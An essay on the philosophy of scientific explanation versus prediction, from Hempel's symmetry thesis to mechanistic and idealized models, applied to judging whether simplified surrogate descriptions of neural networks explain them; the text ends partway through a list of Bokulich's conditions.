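# Prediction and explanation in scientific models, and what the difference means for explaining neural networks

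## What it is to predict, to explain and to model

Prediction and explanation are two of the main aims of science. A prediction states what a system does or will do, and an explanation states why. A scientific model can serve either aim, or both. Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have argued over how the two relate, and in particular whether a model that correctly predicts a system's behavior also explains it.

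Engineers build a small model of a bridge, place it in a wind tunnel and turn up the wind until the deck begins to twist. If they have built and scaled the model properly, the real bridge will probably twist too. This prediction gives them time to change the design, but it doesn't explain why the deck twists. The same model may later help them find the reason, though they will have to do more than watch it.

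People who study neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, often replace a network with something simpler and check how well the simpler thing predicts what the network does. The subject of this report is whether good predictions show that they have explained the network.

### Predictions and why-questions

In ordinary speech a prediction concerns the future, but philosophers use the word more widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers counted a consequence of a theory as a prediction only if nobody had verified it when the theorist built the theory. That rule makes a fact's support for a theory depend on when somebody happened to discover the fact, which seems wrong. Later writers therefore asked whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory. The standard example is the slow shift in the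 point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun. Astronomers knew about the shift before Einstein published general relativity, but on this account he did not use it to build the theory, so the theory predicted it. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, treats this wider sense as roughly the current meaning of "novel prediction".

A person can predict what other people already know. Someone who works out the date of a medieval eclipse from the laws of motion, without consulting a chronicle, has predicted the eclipse. Nearly all tests on neural networks are of this kind. Researchers can find out what the network does on any input, and they test whether a description of the network correctly predicts its output on inputs that weren't used to make the description.

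Philosophers of science mostly use "explanation" to mean an account of why something happens, and leave aside explanations of what a word means or how to bake a pie. The thing to be explained is called the explanandum, which in the wind tunnel is the twisting of the deck. An account can be accurate without being explanatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species' plumage without error and still explain nothing that a biologist wants explained.

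Bas van Fraassen, who treated explanations as answers to questions, pointed out that a why-question usually implies a contrast. In his example, someone who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may want to know why this conductor is warped while another one is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before, and the two questions can have different answers. Similarly, asking why the bridge's deck twists when the older bridge's deck does not is different from asking why it twists at this wind speed and not at a lower one.

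Van Fraassen also held that context determines what sort of fact counts as a relevant answer. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that, with no limit on relevance, the position of the stars could explain the time of somebody's death. One can accept the point about contrasts without settling this dispute, because a contrast only specifies more exactly what is being explained.

In the study of causes, an intervention is a change that someone makes to one part of a system from outside to see what depends on that part, such as giving a drug to a randomly chosen half of a group of patients. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took the drug would have recovered without it. James Woodward built a theory of explanation on such questions. In his view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models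 in Science* summarises, an explanation shows what difference it would have made to the explanandum if the factors it cites had been different.

Even a successful intervention may leave a good deal unexplained. A drug trial can establish that a drug causes recovery, and so explain why a patient recovered, without showing how the drug works in the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) notes that philosophers who look for mechanisms therefore do not regard a correct statement of cause and effect as a description of a mechanism.

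### Models and their targets

*Models*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a model as a representation of some object, behaviour or system that somebody wants to understand. Philosophers call the real thing it represents the target system. For a wooden car in a wind tunnel, the target system is the car that people will drive. The wooden car has the right shape but the wrong material, and every scale model similarly matches its target in only some respects. An equation can also be a model, such as one that describes the swing of a pendulum.

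Many models contain deliberate falsehoods, called idealizations. A physicist who calculates how a puck slides across an ice rink may assume that the ice has no friction, though real ice has a little. How much harm an idealization does depends on the case. Neglecting friction is reasonable for skis on an icy slope but a bad mistake for two blocks of iron sliding against each other. A falsehood in a model therefore does not prove that the model fails to explain.

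A phenomenological model, on the most common definition, represents only the observable properties of its target and not any hidden mechanisms. Such a model can still predict very well. Much of the difficulty in explaining neural networks is telling whether a description of a network is only phenomenological or also represents the network's mechanisms.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers, the inputs, into another, the outputs. The inputs describe something, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph or the age of a person applying for insurance. The outputs are the network's answer.

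In between lie layers of small units. Each unit takes the numbers that reach it from the layer before, multiplies each one by a number of its own, which is a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant. In many networks the unit then passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on zero if it is negative. In symbols:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is the constant, and $a$ is the unit's activation, the number it produces for this input. No single unit does anything more complicated than this calculation. Suppose a unit has two incoming numbers, weights of 0.5 and −2, and a constant of zero. If 10 and 3 come in, the sum is 5 − 6 = −1 and the activation is 0. If 10 and 2 come in, the sum is 5 − 4 = 1 and the activation is also 1.

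For example, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to estimate medical insurance costs. It has 32 units in its first layer, 16 in its second and one output unit, which gives the estimated cost. Each of the 16 units takes all 32 activations from the first layer as input, so there are 512 weights between those two layers alone, while large language models have billions of weights.

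A program sets the network's weights through training. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. The program compares these answers with the correct ones for a set of examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts every weight a little accordingly. It then repeats the process. Eshbaugh's experiments used 50 to 200 passes through the data. The developers design this procedure and supply the examples, but they do not design what comes out of it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases the developers do not understand it either.

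The developers of a neural network can read every weight, while a biologist studying a brain has nothing comparable. From the weights, developers can compute the network's output for any input, and they can change one weight and compute what the output would have been. This raises the question of what is left to explain.

Suppose a woman wants to know why the insurance network estimates higher costs for her than for her brother, and someone gives her all the weights. She can recalculate both estimates and confirm that hers is higher, but she already knew that. She still cannot say which differences between them raised her estimate, or whether the network would treat other people in the same way. She asked about a contrast, and she cannot tell from the weights alone which numbers bear on it and which hundreds do not. Michael Strevens makes a similar point about a broken window. A complete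 physical account of the impact would include countless influences that affected only the pattern of the cracks, and an explanation of why the window broke at all should leave them out. Other philosophers, including Carl Craver, want explanations to contain a great deal of detail, but only relevant detail.

Even when a network's weights contain all the information needed to explain how it works, someone still has to work out the explanation. For example, researchers trained a small network to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve, but the network used a Fourier transform, a technique that rewrites numbers as combinations of waves. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the researchers understood this only in retrospect, although they could see every part of the network throughout and needed no other information.

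### Describing a network more simply

Mechanistic interpretability research looks for the mechanisms inside a neural network. Researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. To test a proposal, they ask whether it makes good predictions about the network. They also warn that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. A score for predictive accuracy does not show whether the predictions rest on knowledge of the mechanism, as the definition requires.

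The researchers usually end up with a simplified description that stands in for all or part of the network, and they offer it as an account of what the network does. It may be a straight-line formula or a short set of if-then rules. The technical literature tends to call it a "surrogate" or just a "model", which is confusing because the network is also called a "model".

The usual way to grade a simplified description is by its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the network's. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations of AI systems, lists 34 references for this kind of comparison. Eshbaugh's version shows what such a score measures. Write $f(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$, and $g(x)$ for the output of the straight-line formula that comes closest to it. The score is

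$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

The top of the fraction is the average squared gap between formula and network, and the bottom is how much the network's outputs vary. A perfect match scores 1, and a formula that does no better than always guessing the network's average output scores 0. The insurance network's score was 0.92, so a straight line reproduces most of the variation in that network's outputs.

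Only outputs appear in the formula. Mechanistic faithfulness is a different property: a simplified description has it if it reaches its outputs by the steps that the network takes. Clock arithmetic separates the two cleanly. "Add the numbers and subtract twelve if the sum is too large" agrees with a network that has learned the task perfectly on every single input, so its fidelity could not be higher. As an account of what happens inside a network that works with waves, it is wrong. (The vocabulary is no help here, because *Unifying VXAI* files the comparison of outputs under the name "output faithfulness".)

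Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) state in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many procedures can carry out the same task, so success at the task does not reveal which one a system uses. They do not conclude that behaviour is poor evidence. Odd behaviour in unusual cases and the way a system breaks down can indicate one procedure rather than another. A high average match on ordinary inputs is much weaker evidence.

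A model can also fall between matching a system's outputs and matching its steps. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when an openly available language model can stand in for a closed one, separates three levels of similarity. Two systems may make similar predictions, respond alike when an experimenter removes the same pieces of the input, or share internal mechanisms. Anyone who can obtain the probabilities that both systems assign to their outputs can check the first two levels, but checking the third requires access to the systems' internals. Like the drug trial, the second level shows what the output depends on but not how.

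### Explaining the network and explaining the world

People often confuse two questions about neural networks. The first is whether a network that predicts the world also explains it. For example, some networks predict protein structures, which no human can do from the sequence alone, and Sharkey and colleagues hope that scientists might learn something about protein folding by studying these networks. In this case the protein is the target system and the network is the model. The second question is whether a simplified description that predicts a network's behavior also explains the network. Here the network is the target system and the description is the model, so it doesn't matter whether the network's own predictions are correct.

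Eshbaugh's measurements show that a straight line can imitate a network closely and still predict the data worse than a line fitted without the network. On actual insurance costs, the network scored 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a straight line fitted directly to the cost data scored 0.78. The line that imitated the network, with a fidelity of 0.92, scored only 0.67. The size of the gap between the two lines calls for some caution, because part of it must come from how this network and the imitating line were fitted. If the network's errors had no linear relation to its inputs, the best line through its outputs would also be the best line through the data.

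A second experiment, on Californian house prices, does not depend on that comparison. Eshbaugh trained a network on homes in the middle 80 per cent by income, then tested it on both that group and the top tenth. The straight-line imitation matched the network about equally well in both groups, with a fidelity score near 0.65. The imitation's typical error on real prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group, in the units of the dataset, but 0.086 smaller in the top tenth. The network had become a worse guide to prices, but the fidelity score barely changed, as expected, because it only measures how closely the imitation matches the network.

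Eshbaugh presents this as a limitation of fidelity. It is a limitation for anyone who wants to learn about houses, but not for anyone who wants to learn about the network, because an explanation of a network has to cover its mistakes too. For example, some image networks identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. This reflects how fish are photographed and teaches a zoologist nothing about fish, but it correctly explains why such a network labels an image "fish". An explanation that cited fins and scales would be wrong, no matter how often its predictions matched the network's outputs.

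## The claim that explaining and predicting are the same thing

Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) makes a claim close to the idea that explaining and predicting are the same thing. If they were, anyone who could predict a network's outputs from a simple formula would already have explained the network. Most philosophers of science had given up the paper's claim by the late 1960s, but their arguments over it show where explanation and prediction differ.

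Before 1948 many philosophers thought that explanation did not belong in science. According to Heather Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), they left it to metaphysics and theology, whereas the value of prediction had always been clear. Hempel and Oppenheim made explanation respectable by treating it as a logical argument with the same form as a prediction.

### Explanation as derivation

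If someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the column drops briefly and then rises quickly. In Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation, the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room inside, so the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the column rises. Part of this explanation describes particular circumstances, such as the thermometer being a glass tube partly filled with mercury and now being in hot water. The rest consists of general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the two parts logically imply that the column will drop and then rise.

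Hempel and Oppenheim took this to be the basic pattern of scientific explanation. They gave the name "explanans" to the statements that do the explaining, and they set four conditions:

- The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
- The explanans must include at least one general law, and the derivation must fail without it.
- It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the explanans by observation or experiment.
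- Every statement in the explanans must be true.

The condition about laws excludes some trivial derivations. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel discusses soap bubbles that grow and then shrink at the rim of a freshly washed glass. "The bubbles grew and then shrank" implies "the bubbles grew", but it doesn't explain why they grew. A generalisation can also be true without being a law. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure can explain why a particular gas expanded, but if every member of a school board happens to be bald, that doesn't explain why one of them is. Hempel admitted that he could not say exactly what separates laws from accidental generalisations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists this as an unsolved problem for defenders of the account.

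Hempel and Oppenheim considered weakening the fourth condition to require only that the evidence strongly support the explanans. They rejected this because a correct explanation could then stop being correct when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to say that such an account had never been correct, even though people once had good reason to believe it.

With $C$ for the particular circumstances, $L$ for the laws and $E$ for the explanandum, the pattern is

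$$\frac{C_1, C_2, \dots, C_k \qquad L_1, L_2, \dots, L_r}{E}$$

where the line means "therefore". Hempel later named this the deductive-nomological account, "nomological" meaning roughly "to do with laws".

Explanation and prediction follow the same pattern and differ only in timing. People explain $E$ when they know it happened and then find laws and circumstances that imply it, and they predict $E$ when they derive it from those laws and circumstances before it happens. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction, had somebody thought of it in time. They faulted everyday explanations on this ground. For example, people say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, since it leaves out the laws and most of the relevant circumstances.

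Philosophers came to call this view the symmetry thesis. Hempel later divided it into the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and the claim that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He was much more confident of the first.

### Predictions that explain nothing

Anyone who judges an explanation purely by its predictions is relying on the claim that adequate predictions explain. The best-known objection to it concerns a flagpole, in an example that goes back to Sylvain Bromberger. Suppose that a vertical pole 10 metres high stands on level ground, and that the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow follows by trigonometry:

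$$\text{shadow} = \frac{\text{height}}{\tan 45^\circ} = \frac{10}{1} = 10 \text{ metres}$$

This derivation satisfies all four conditions, and it does seem to explain the length of the shadow. But the same law also allows the calculation to run backwards:

$$\text{height} = \text{shadow} \times \tan 45^\circ = 10 \times 1 = 10 \text{ metres}$$

This derivation also satisfies the four conditions, and a surveyor who can't climb the pole could safely rely on it. But it runs in the wrong direction, from effect to cause. The pole is 10 metres high because somebody made it that high, not because its shadow is 10 metres long. When the sun later reaches 60 degrees, the shadow will be only about 5.8 metres long, but the pole's height won't change. If somebody saws two metres off the pole, the shadow at 45 degrees will shrink to 8 metres.

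Hempel discussed a very similar case. A pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds to swing there and back, and a law lets us derive either the length or the time from the other. He granted that people more readily accept the length as an explanation of the time than the reverse, and suggested that this is because they can adjust the length and thereby control the time. But he found this reason questionable, since people can also change the time, by changing the length.

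I think that reply supports the point it was meant to counter, since one has to adjust the length in both cases.

The difference is clearer when gravity changes. On the Moon, the same 100-centimetre pendulum would take almost five seconds to swing there and back, but its length would stay the same.

Hempel distinguished between asking why something is so and asking why anyone should believe that it is so. This distinction fits these cases better than his reply does. The shadow is an excellent reason to believe that the pole is 10 metres high, but it doesn't explain the height. The four conditions cannot separate the two kinds of answer because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* points out, Hempel's theory covers only logical form and leaves out any physical connection between the facts.

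The barometer example has a different defect. Suppose that in some region a storm follows every sharp fall in the barometer. One can then derive from this regularity and a sharp fall this morning that a storm is coming. The forecast is sound, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. Sealing the barometer in a chamber and pumping out the air would produce the low reading without the storm.

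Hempel raised a similar medical case. Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots inside the cheeks, appear early in measles, so a doctor can use them to predict the fever that follows. Hempel accepted that people would not say the spots explain the fever, but he suggested that the reason might be that they doubt the link is a law. For example, injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce spots and no further illness. The same defence could apply to the barometer in its chamber, but it doesn't help with the flagpole, because the link between height and shadow has no such exceptions. Even with measles, people expect exceptions because they already know that the fever is caused by the virus and not by the spots.

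Wesley Salmon's example relies on a regularity without exceptions, that no man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant. John Jones took his wife's pills every day for a year, so it follows that he did not become pregnant. The premises are true and guarantee the prediction, but the pills are irrelevant, because Jones would not have become pregnant without them. A defender of the account could forbid premises that mention more than the conclusion needs, since "no man becomes pregnant" would have been enough. That rule would exclude the Jones example, but not the flagpole and barometer examples.

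Hempel eventually left it an open question whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He was troubled most by Israel Scheffler's point about predictions that use no laws. If the electrical resistance of every metal tested so far has risen with temperature, the results are a good basis for predicting that the next piece of metal will behave the same way, but they don't explain why it does. Hempel replied that such a prediction implicitly relies on a statistical law about how the samples were drawn, according to some theories of statistical inference, but needs no law according to others. Elsewhere in the same essay he wrote that explanations require general principles and predictions can do without them, which comes close to giving up the claim that explaining and predicting are the same thing.

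### Explanations that could not have predicted

Hempel continued to hold that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He thought an acceptable answer to "Why did this happen?" must show that people had good grounds to expect the event, with certainty or at least high probability, because otherwise nobody would have reason to say "That explains it".

Michael Scriven's counterexample was paresis, a disease that only people with syphilis develop. A patient's earlier syphilis seems to explain his paresis, but only a small percentage of people with syphilis develop it. Suppose the figure is one in ten. A doctor who knows only that a man has syphilis should predict that he will not get paresis, and will be right nine times out of ten. In the tenth case, the doctor will cite the syphilis to explain the paresis, even though it gave the doctor no grounds to expect the disease.

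Hempel answered that syphilis alone does not explain paresis, because paresis rarely follows it. He pointed out that only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket does not explain why a man won.

On van Fraassen's point about contrasts, whether syphilis explains a man's paresis depends on whom he is compared with. Syphilis explains why he has paresis and his neighbour, who never had syphilis, does not, but it doesn't explain why he has it and other people with syphilis do not. Similarly, the ticket explains why the sweepstakes winner won and his brother, who never bought one, did not, but it doesn't explain why he won and the other ticket-holders lost. Hempel's reply is convincing only for the contrast with other ticket-holders, so Scriven's example still holds for the contrast with the healthy neighbour.

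Hempel also had a more general defence, which he illustrated with skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes some cases, but most people exposed to it do not develop cancer. Suppose that some people are sensitive to the radiation and always develop cancer after heavy exposure. Exposure and sensitivity together then imply the cancer, so anyone who had known about both could have predicted it. But the cancer may be the only evidence that the patient was sensitive. Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing". He argued that they aren't circular, because someone who asks why a patient has cancer already accepts that the patient has it, so the explanation doesn't have to prove it.

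Hempel treated another of Scriven's examples, a collapsed bridge, in the same way. Investigators may rule out excessive load and external damage, find signs of metal fatigue, and conclude that fatigue brought the bridge down. They know the fatigue was severe enough only because the bridge fell. They could not have predicted the collapse, but Hempel claimed only that they could have if they had known beforehand how severe the fatigue was.

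This defence protects the claim by making it much less useful. Investigators can have a correct explanation of one collapse and still be unable to say which bridge will fall next. The defence also assumes that some further fact, like sensitivity to radiation, separates the cases in which the effect follows from those in which it does not. According to quantum theory, there may be no such fact in radioactive decay. Norwood Russell Hanson argued that physicists can fully explain the emission of a single particle after it happens, even though their laws did not allow them to predict it. Hempel replied that if the laws give only a probability for the emission, the explanation can only be probabilistic too.

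That brings back Hempel's demand for high probability, which has odd results. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients recover from an infection without treatment and 40 per cent recover with a certain drug. On Hempel's rule, the drug cannot explain anyone's recovery, because recovery remains unlikely even with it. Yet a useless tablet could count as explaining recovery from a cold if nearly everyone who takes it is well within a fortnight. Salmon came to hold that high probability has no special explanatory value, and that an explanation needs to get the probabilities right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* sketches an alternative, using a case in which a radioactive source kills a cat. Roughly, the source explains the death if the cat would not have died without it and if such a source has some chance, however small, of causing such a death. Syphilis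 can explain paresis under this proposal.

### Keeping prediction in the picture

Philosophers who rejected the symmetry thesis tended to lose interest in prediction altogether, and Douglas thinks they went too far. She points to a paragraph in the 1948 paper in which Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that explanation matters because it helps people anticipate and, to some extent, control events. Hempel left that paragraph out when he reprinted the paper in 1965. Douglas wants to recover its idea without the claim that explanations and predictions share a logical form.

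Douglas begins by asking why anyone should want explanations. Salmon once argued that even a being who could predict everything would still want them, though he later wrote that such a being would have no occasion to ask why. Douglas replies that people cannot predict everything, and that the world is too complicated for them to handle as a mass of separate facts. Explanations organise the facts so that people can work out what else should be true. Overconfidence and hindsight can also produce the feeling of having understood something, so that feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct, and new predictions are a better check.

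Douglas therefore asks less of an explanation than Hempel did. It doesn't have to be able to predict the event it explains, but it should help people make further testable predictions. Scriven had offered evolutionary biology as a science that explains without predicting. Douglas answers that evolutionary theory predicts a great deal, including which fossils should turn up in rocks of a given age and how similar the genes of different species should be. By contrast, Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots doesn't count as a scientific explanation, even though it describes a cause, because it gives no clear idea of what else to expect.

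One of Hempel's examples fits her view well. In the seventeenth century, people knew that a suction pump could not raise water more than about 34 feet. Evangelista Torricelli proposed that the air has weight and pushes the water up the pipe until the weight of the water balances it. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of mercury only a little under two and a half feet high. Torricelli tested this and found that it did. His explanation also implied that the column should be shorter at high altitude, where there is less air above it. A few years later, Pascal's brother-in-law carried a column of mercury up the Puy-de-Dôme, a mountain in central France, and the mercury sank as he climbed.

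However, Douglas's test cannot distinguish an explanation from a mere correlation. The rule that storms follow a falling barometer also yields a new prediction each time the barometer falls, and most of these predictions may be correct. Douglas uses the test to separate scientific explanations from unscientific ones, not to deal with such counterexamples. The usual response to them is Woodward's causal account, on which an explanatory relationship is one that people could in principle use to change the thing being explained.

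Predictive success is evidence for an explanation, but it does not make something an explanation. The strength of that evidence is disputed. *Explanation v. Prediction* (1994) describes a standard view, held by William Whewell and Karl Popper among others, that a theory gains more support from predicting new facts than from explaining the facts that prompted it. The historian Stephen Brush has challenged this view on historical grounds. Peter Lipton defends it by arguing that scientists who already know a result may bend their theory to fit, which they cannot do before they know it. Douglas accepts this argument. *State of the field* takes a similar position, that successful prediction is valuable only as a means to other assurances, but that scientists can rarely get those assurances with confidence in any other way.

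A correct prediction is also weak evidence for an explanation if rival accounts lead to the same prediction. On level ground, the rule that a falling barometer means a storm is coming and the explanation in terms of air pressure may give the same forecasts for years. Their predictions differ when someone carries a barometer up a mountain such as the Puy-de-Dôme, because the mercury falls throughout the climb and the rule wrongly predicts a storm.

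## What a predictive model needs in order to explain

The rule that storms follow a falling barometer predicts storms but doesn't explain them. Philosophers have made several proposals about what a merely predictive model like this would need in order to explain.

### Asking what would have happened

Many of the proposals start from Woodward's condition that an explanation must show how the phenomenon would have differed under various interventions on the factors it cites. The rule that a falling barometer predicts a storm fails this condition, because forcing the reading down does not cause a storm.

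A formula can fail the condition by leaving most such questions unanswered. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of visible light that glowing hydrogen gives off. In nanometres, it is

$$\lambda = 364.56 \times \frac{n^2}{n^2 - 4}$$

where $n$ is 3, 4, 5 and so on. Putting in 3 gives 656.2, the wavelength of a red line in hydrogen's spectrum, and putting in 4 gives 486.1, a blue-green line. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, counts the formula among the models that predict without explaining. Someone who wants to know what a strong magnetic field would do to the red line, or what would happen if the nucleus had twice the charge, can't find out from the formula, because neither the field nor the charge appears in it.

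Craver treats the difference as one of degree. A merely predictive model answers some what-if questions, and an explanation answers more, which gives people more control. His example is Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a tube without letting it drop into a trap in the bottom. Only three of the seven learned to do it, apparently by following the rule of inserting the stick at the end farther from the peanut. Povinelli then turned the tube over so that the trap was on top and couldn't catch the peanut. The chimpanzees kept following their rule, although either end would now have worked. Because the rule still got them the peanut, they couldn't tell from their success that the trap no longer mattered.

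The main objection to Woodward's condition is that some explanations depend on facts that nobody could change. Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, discusses Marc Lange's example of 23 strawberries that nobody can divide evenly among three children without cutting one. Adding a strawberry would give each child eight, but the explanation depends mostly on the fact that 23 is not divisible by three, which no intervention could change. Some philosophers therefore keep the what-if questions but drop the requirement that they concern interventions.

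### Mapping the parts

Others think that Woodward asks for too little, since a drug trial can meet his condition without revealing a mechanism. Kaplan and Craver, in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), therefore require a model to map onto the mechanism behind the explanandum. The requirement has two parts:

- The model's variables must correspond to identifiable components, activities or features of organisation in the mechanism.
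- The dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers as well as a person does. They fail both parts of the requirement as a model of the person, because nothing in the person's head corresponds to the lengths of the sticks. For a neural network, the requirement is close to mechanistic faithfulness.

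Craver tests the requirement on a famous model of the nerve impulse. At rest, the inside of a nerve fibre is 60 to 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. During an impulse, sodium ions (charged atoms) rush in and drive the voltage up to about +35 millivolts, and then potassium ions flow out and bring it down again. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured these currents in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, and in 1952 they published this equation:

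$$I = C\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h\,(V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

Here $I$ is the total current across the membrane and $V$ is the voltage. The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The other three are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions. Each of these three is a conductance, which is how easily the ions get through, times the difference between the voltage and the level at which the ions would stop flowing.

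The $G$'s for potassium and sodium are the membrane's maximum conductances for those ions. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ lie between 0 and 1, change with voltage and time, and determine what fraction of the maximum is available. For example, when $n$ is 0.5, $n^4$ is about 0.06, so the potassium conductance is about 6 per cent of its maximum. When $n$ is 0.9, the conductance is about 66 per cent of its maximum.

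Hodgkin and Huxley used this equation to derive the shape, height and speed of the impulse, the stimulus needed to start it, and the fibre's reduced response for a short time afterwards. But they had obtained $n$, $m$ and $h$ by fitting curves to their measurements, and had chosen the powers partly for convenience. They suggested that potassium might cross the membrane only where four particles have all moved into position. If each has done so with probability $n$, the chance that all four have is $n^4$. They warned, however, that the equation's success was no evidence for this mechanism, because equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the impulse equally well.

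Craver accepts Hodgkin and Huxley's own statement that their equations do not explain the nerve impulse. In his view, the equations summarise the membrane's behaviour much as Ptolemy's circles summarised the motion of the planets, and only the later discovery of the channels that ions pass through explained the impulse.

Several philosophers disagree. Marcel Weber argues in *Causes without Mechanisms* (2008) that the curve fitting and the false guesses about the mechanism don't affect whether the model explains, because it meets two of Woodward's criteria. Its generalisations hold under a range of interventions, and it is modular, meaning roughly that someone could change one of the relationships it describes without disturbing the others. Pence's *Potential Controversies* (2017) also describes the model as causal and, in an important sense, explanatory. Craver defended his reading against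 Weber in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*.

In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, Levy points out that right after their warning, Hodgkin and Huxley called simple changes in permeability "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of the phenomena. He thinks they left out the molecules on purpose. Their model assumes only that the membrane contains many separate gates, each either open or shut, and shows how the gates' combined effect produces an impulse. They had some evidence for this assumption. Warming the fibre made the conductance change faster but did not raise its maximum, as expected if the number of gates stays the same. From the late 1970s, researchers could record from single channels, and found that each one switches abruptly and at random. Without needing to know how a channel is built, they added up several hundred of these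 recordings and got a smooth current like that of the whole cell.

Levy and Craver are largely discussing explanations of different things. Given how the membrane's conductances respond to voltage, the model explains the shape of the impulse, but it does not explain why the conductances respond that way. Craver's charge is strongest against the equations for $n$, $m$ and $h$, which describe this response without explaining it. Hodgkin and Huxley's guess about the particles was partly right. The potassium channel does have four subunits, but they twist open instead of moving across the membrane.

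Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that some good explanations in neuroscience do not meet the mapping requirement, which is a further objection that doesn't depend on how one reads the 1952 paper. In her example, as Bokulich describes it, neurons from rats, crustaceans and humans differ in their molecules but respond to stimulation in the same characteristic way. Mathematicians can reduce the detailed models of all these neurons to a single simple model. A model that mapped the parts of the rat neuron would not explain why the other neurons behave the same way.

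### False assumptions in good explanations

If a model had to match its target in every detail, no idealized model could explain anything. Ernan McMullin proposed judging idealizations by whether scientists can remove them, either by putting back what the model left out or by replacing a false assumption with a more realistic one. Theory has to justify the correction. If scientists can repair a model only by adjusting it to fit the data, McMullin considers it suspect, however well it predicts. He counts Alfred Wegener's model of continental drift as a success. Wegener had no account of the forces that could move a continent, and geologists have since replaced his model with plate tectonics, but he was right that the continents had moved.

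Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealization harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value. Their examples come from evolutionary biology. Crows crack walnuts by dropping them, and biologists can calculate the best height from the effort of flying higher and the chance that the shell will break. Such models assume an infinitely large population that reproduces asexually. Real crows drop walnuts from about 3 metres on average. Bokulich reports that Elgin and Sober consider the idealizations harmless when the real value is close to the predicted one. But a close match does not show that each idealization meets their definition, since two large errors can cancel out and leave the prediction correct. A biologist can test whether an assumption is harmless by correcting it and repeating the calculation.

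Michael Strevens thinks a false assumption can even be informative. To explain why a gas at low pressure takes up half the space when the pressure on it doubles, physicists often assume that its molecules never collide with each other. The molecules do collide, but these collisions make no difference to the result, and assuming there are none is a way to point this out.

Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, objects that scientists often can't separate a model's false parts from the parts that do the explaining. For example, water changes abruptly from liquid to gas when it boils. Physicists derive this abrupt change by assuming an infinite number of particles. With a finite number, their mathematics gives only a smooth transition. Robert Batterman makes a similar argument about dripping taps. As a drop breaks off, the liquid forms the same shape regardless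 of the type of liquid or the width of the tap. The explanation treats the liquid as continuous rather than made of molecules, and relies on a mathematical feature that a molecular model does not have.

A defender of harmless idealizations could reply that a litre of water contains more than $10^{25}$ molecules, which makes the smooth transition too steep for any instrument to distinguish from a jump. That seems right about the predicted values, so the assumption may be harmless by Elgin and Sober's definition. But Strevens's account requires the assumption to be about something irrelevant, and it isn't, because physicists use it to derive what they want to explain.

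### Knowing where to trust a model

Bokulich gives an account that allows for such cases. She sets three conditions for an explanation that uses a model:

- The explanation makes essential reference to a model, which may be idealized or even fictional.
- The model correctly captures how the explanandum depends on other things in the target system, so that people can use it to answer a wide range of what-if questions.
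- There is a "justificatory step", which specifies where the model applies and how far people can trust it for the purpose at hand.

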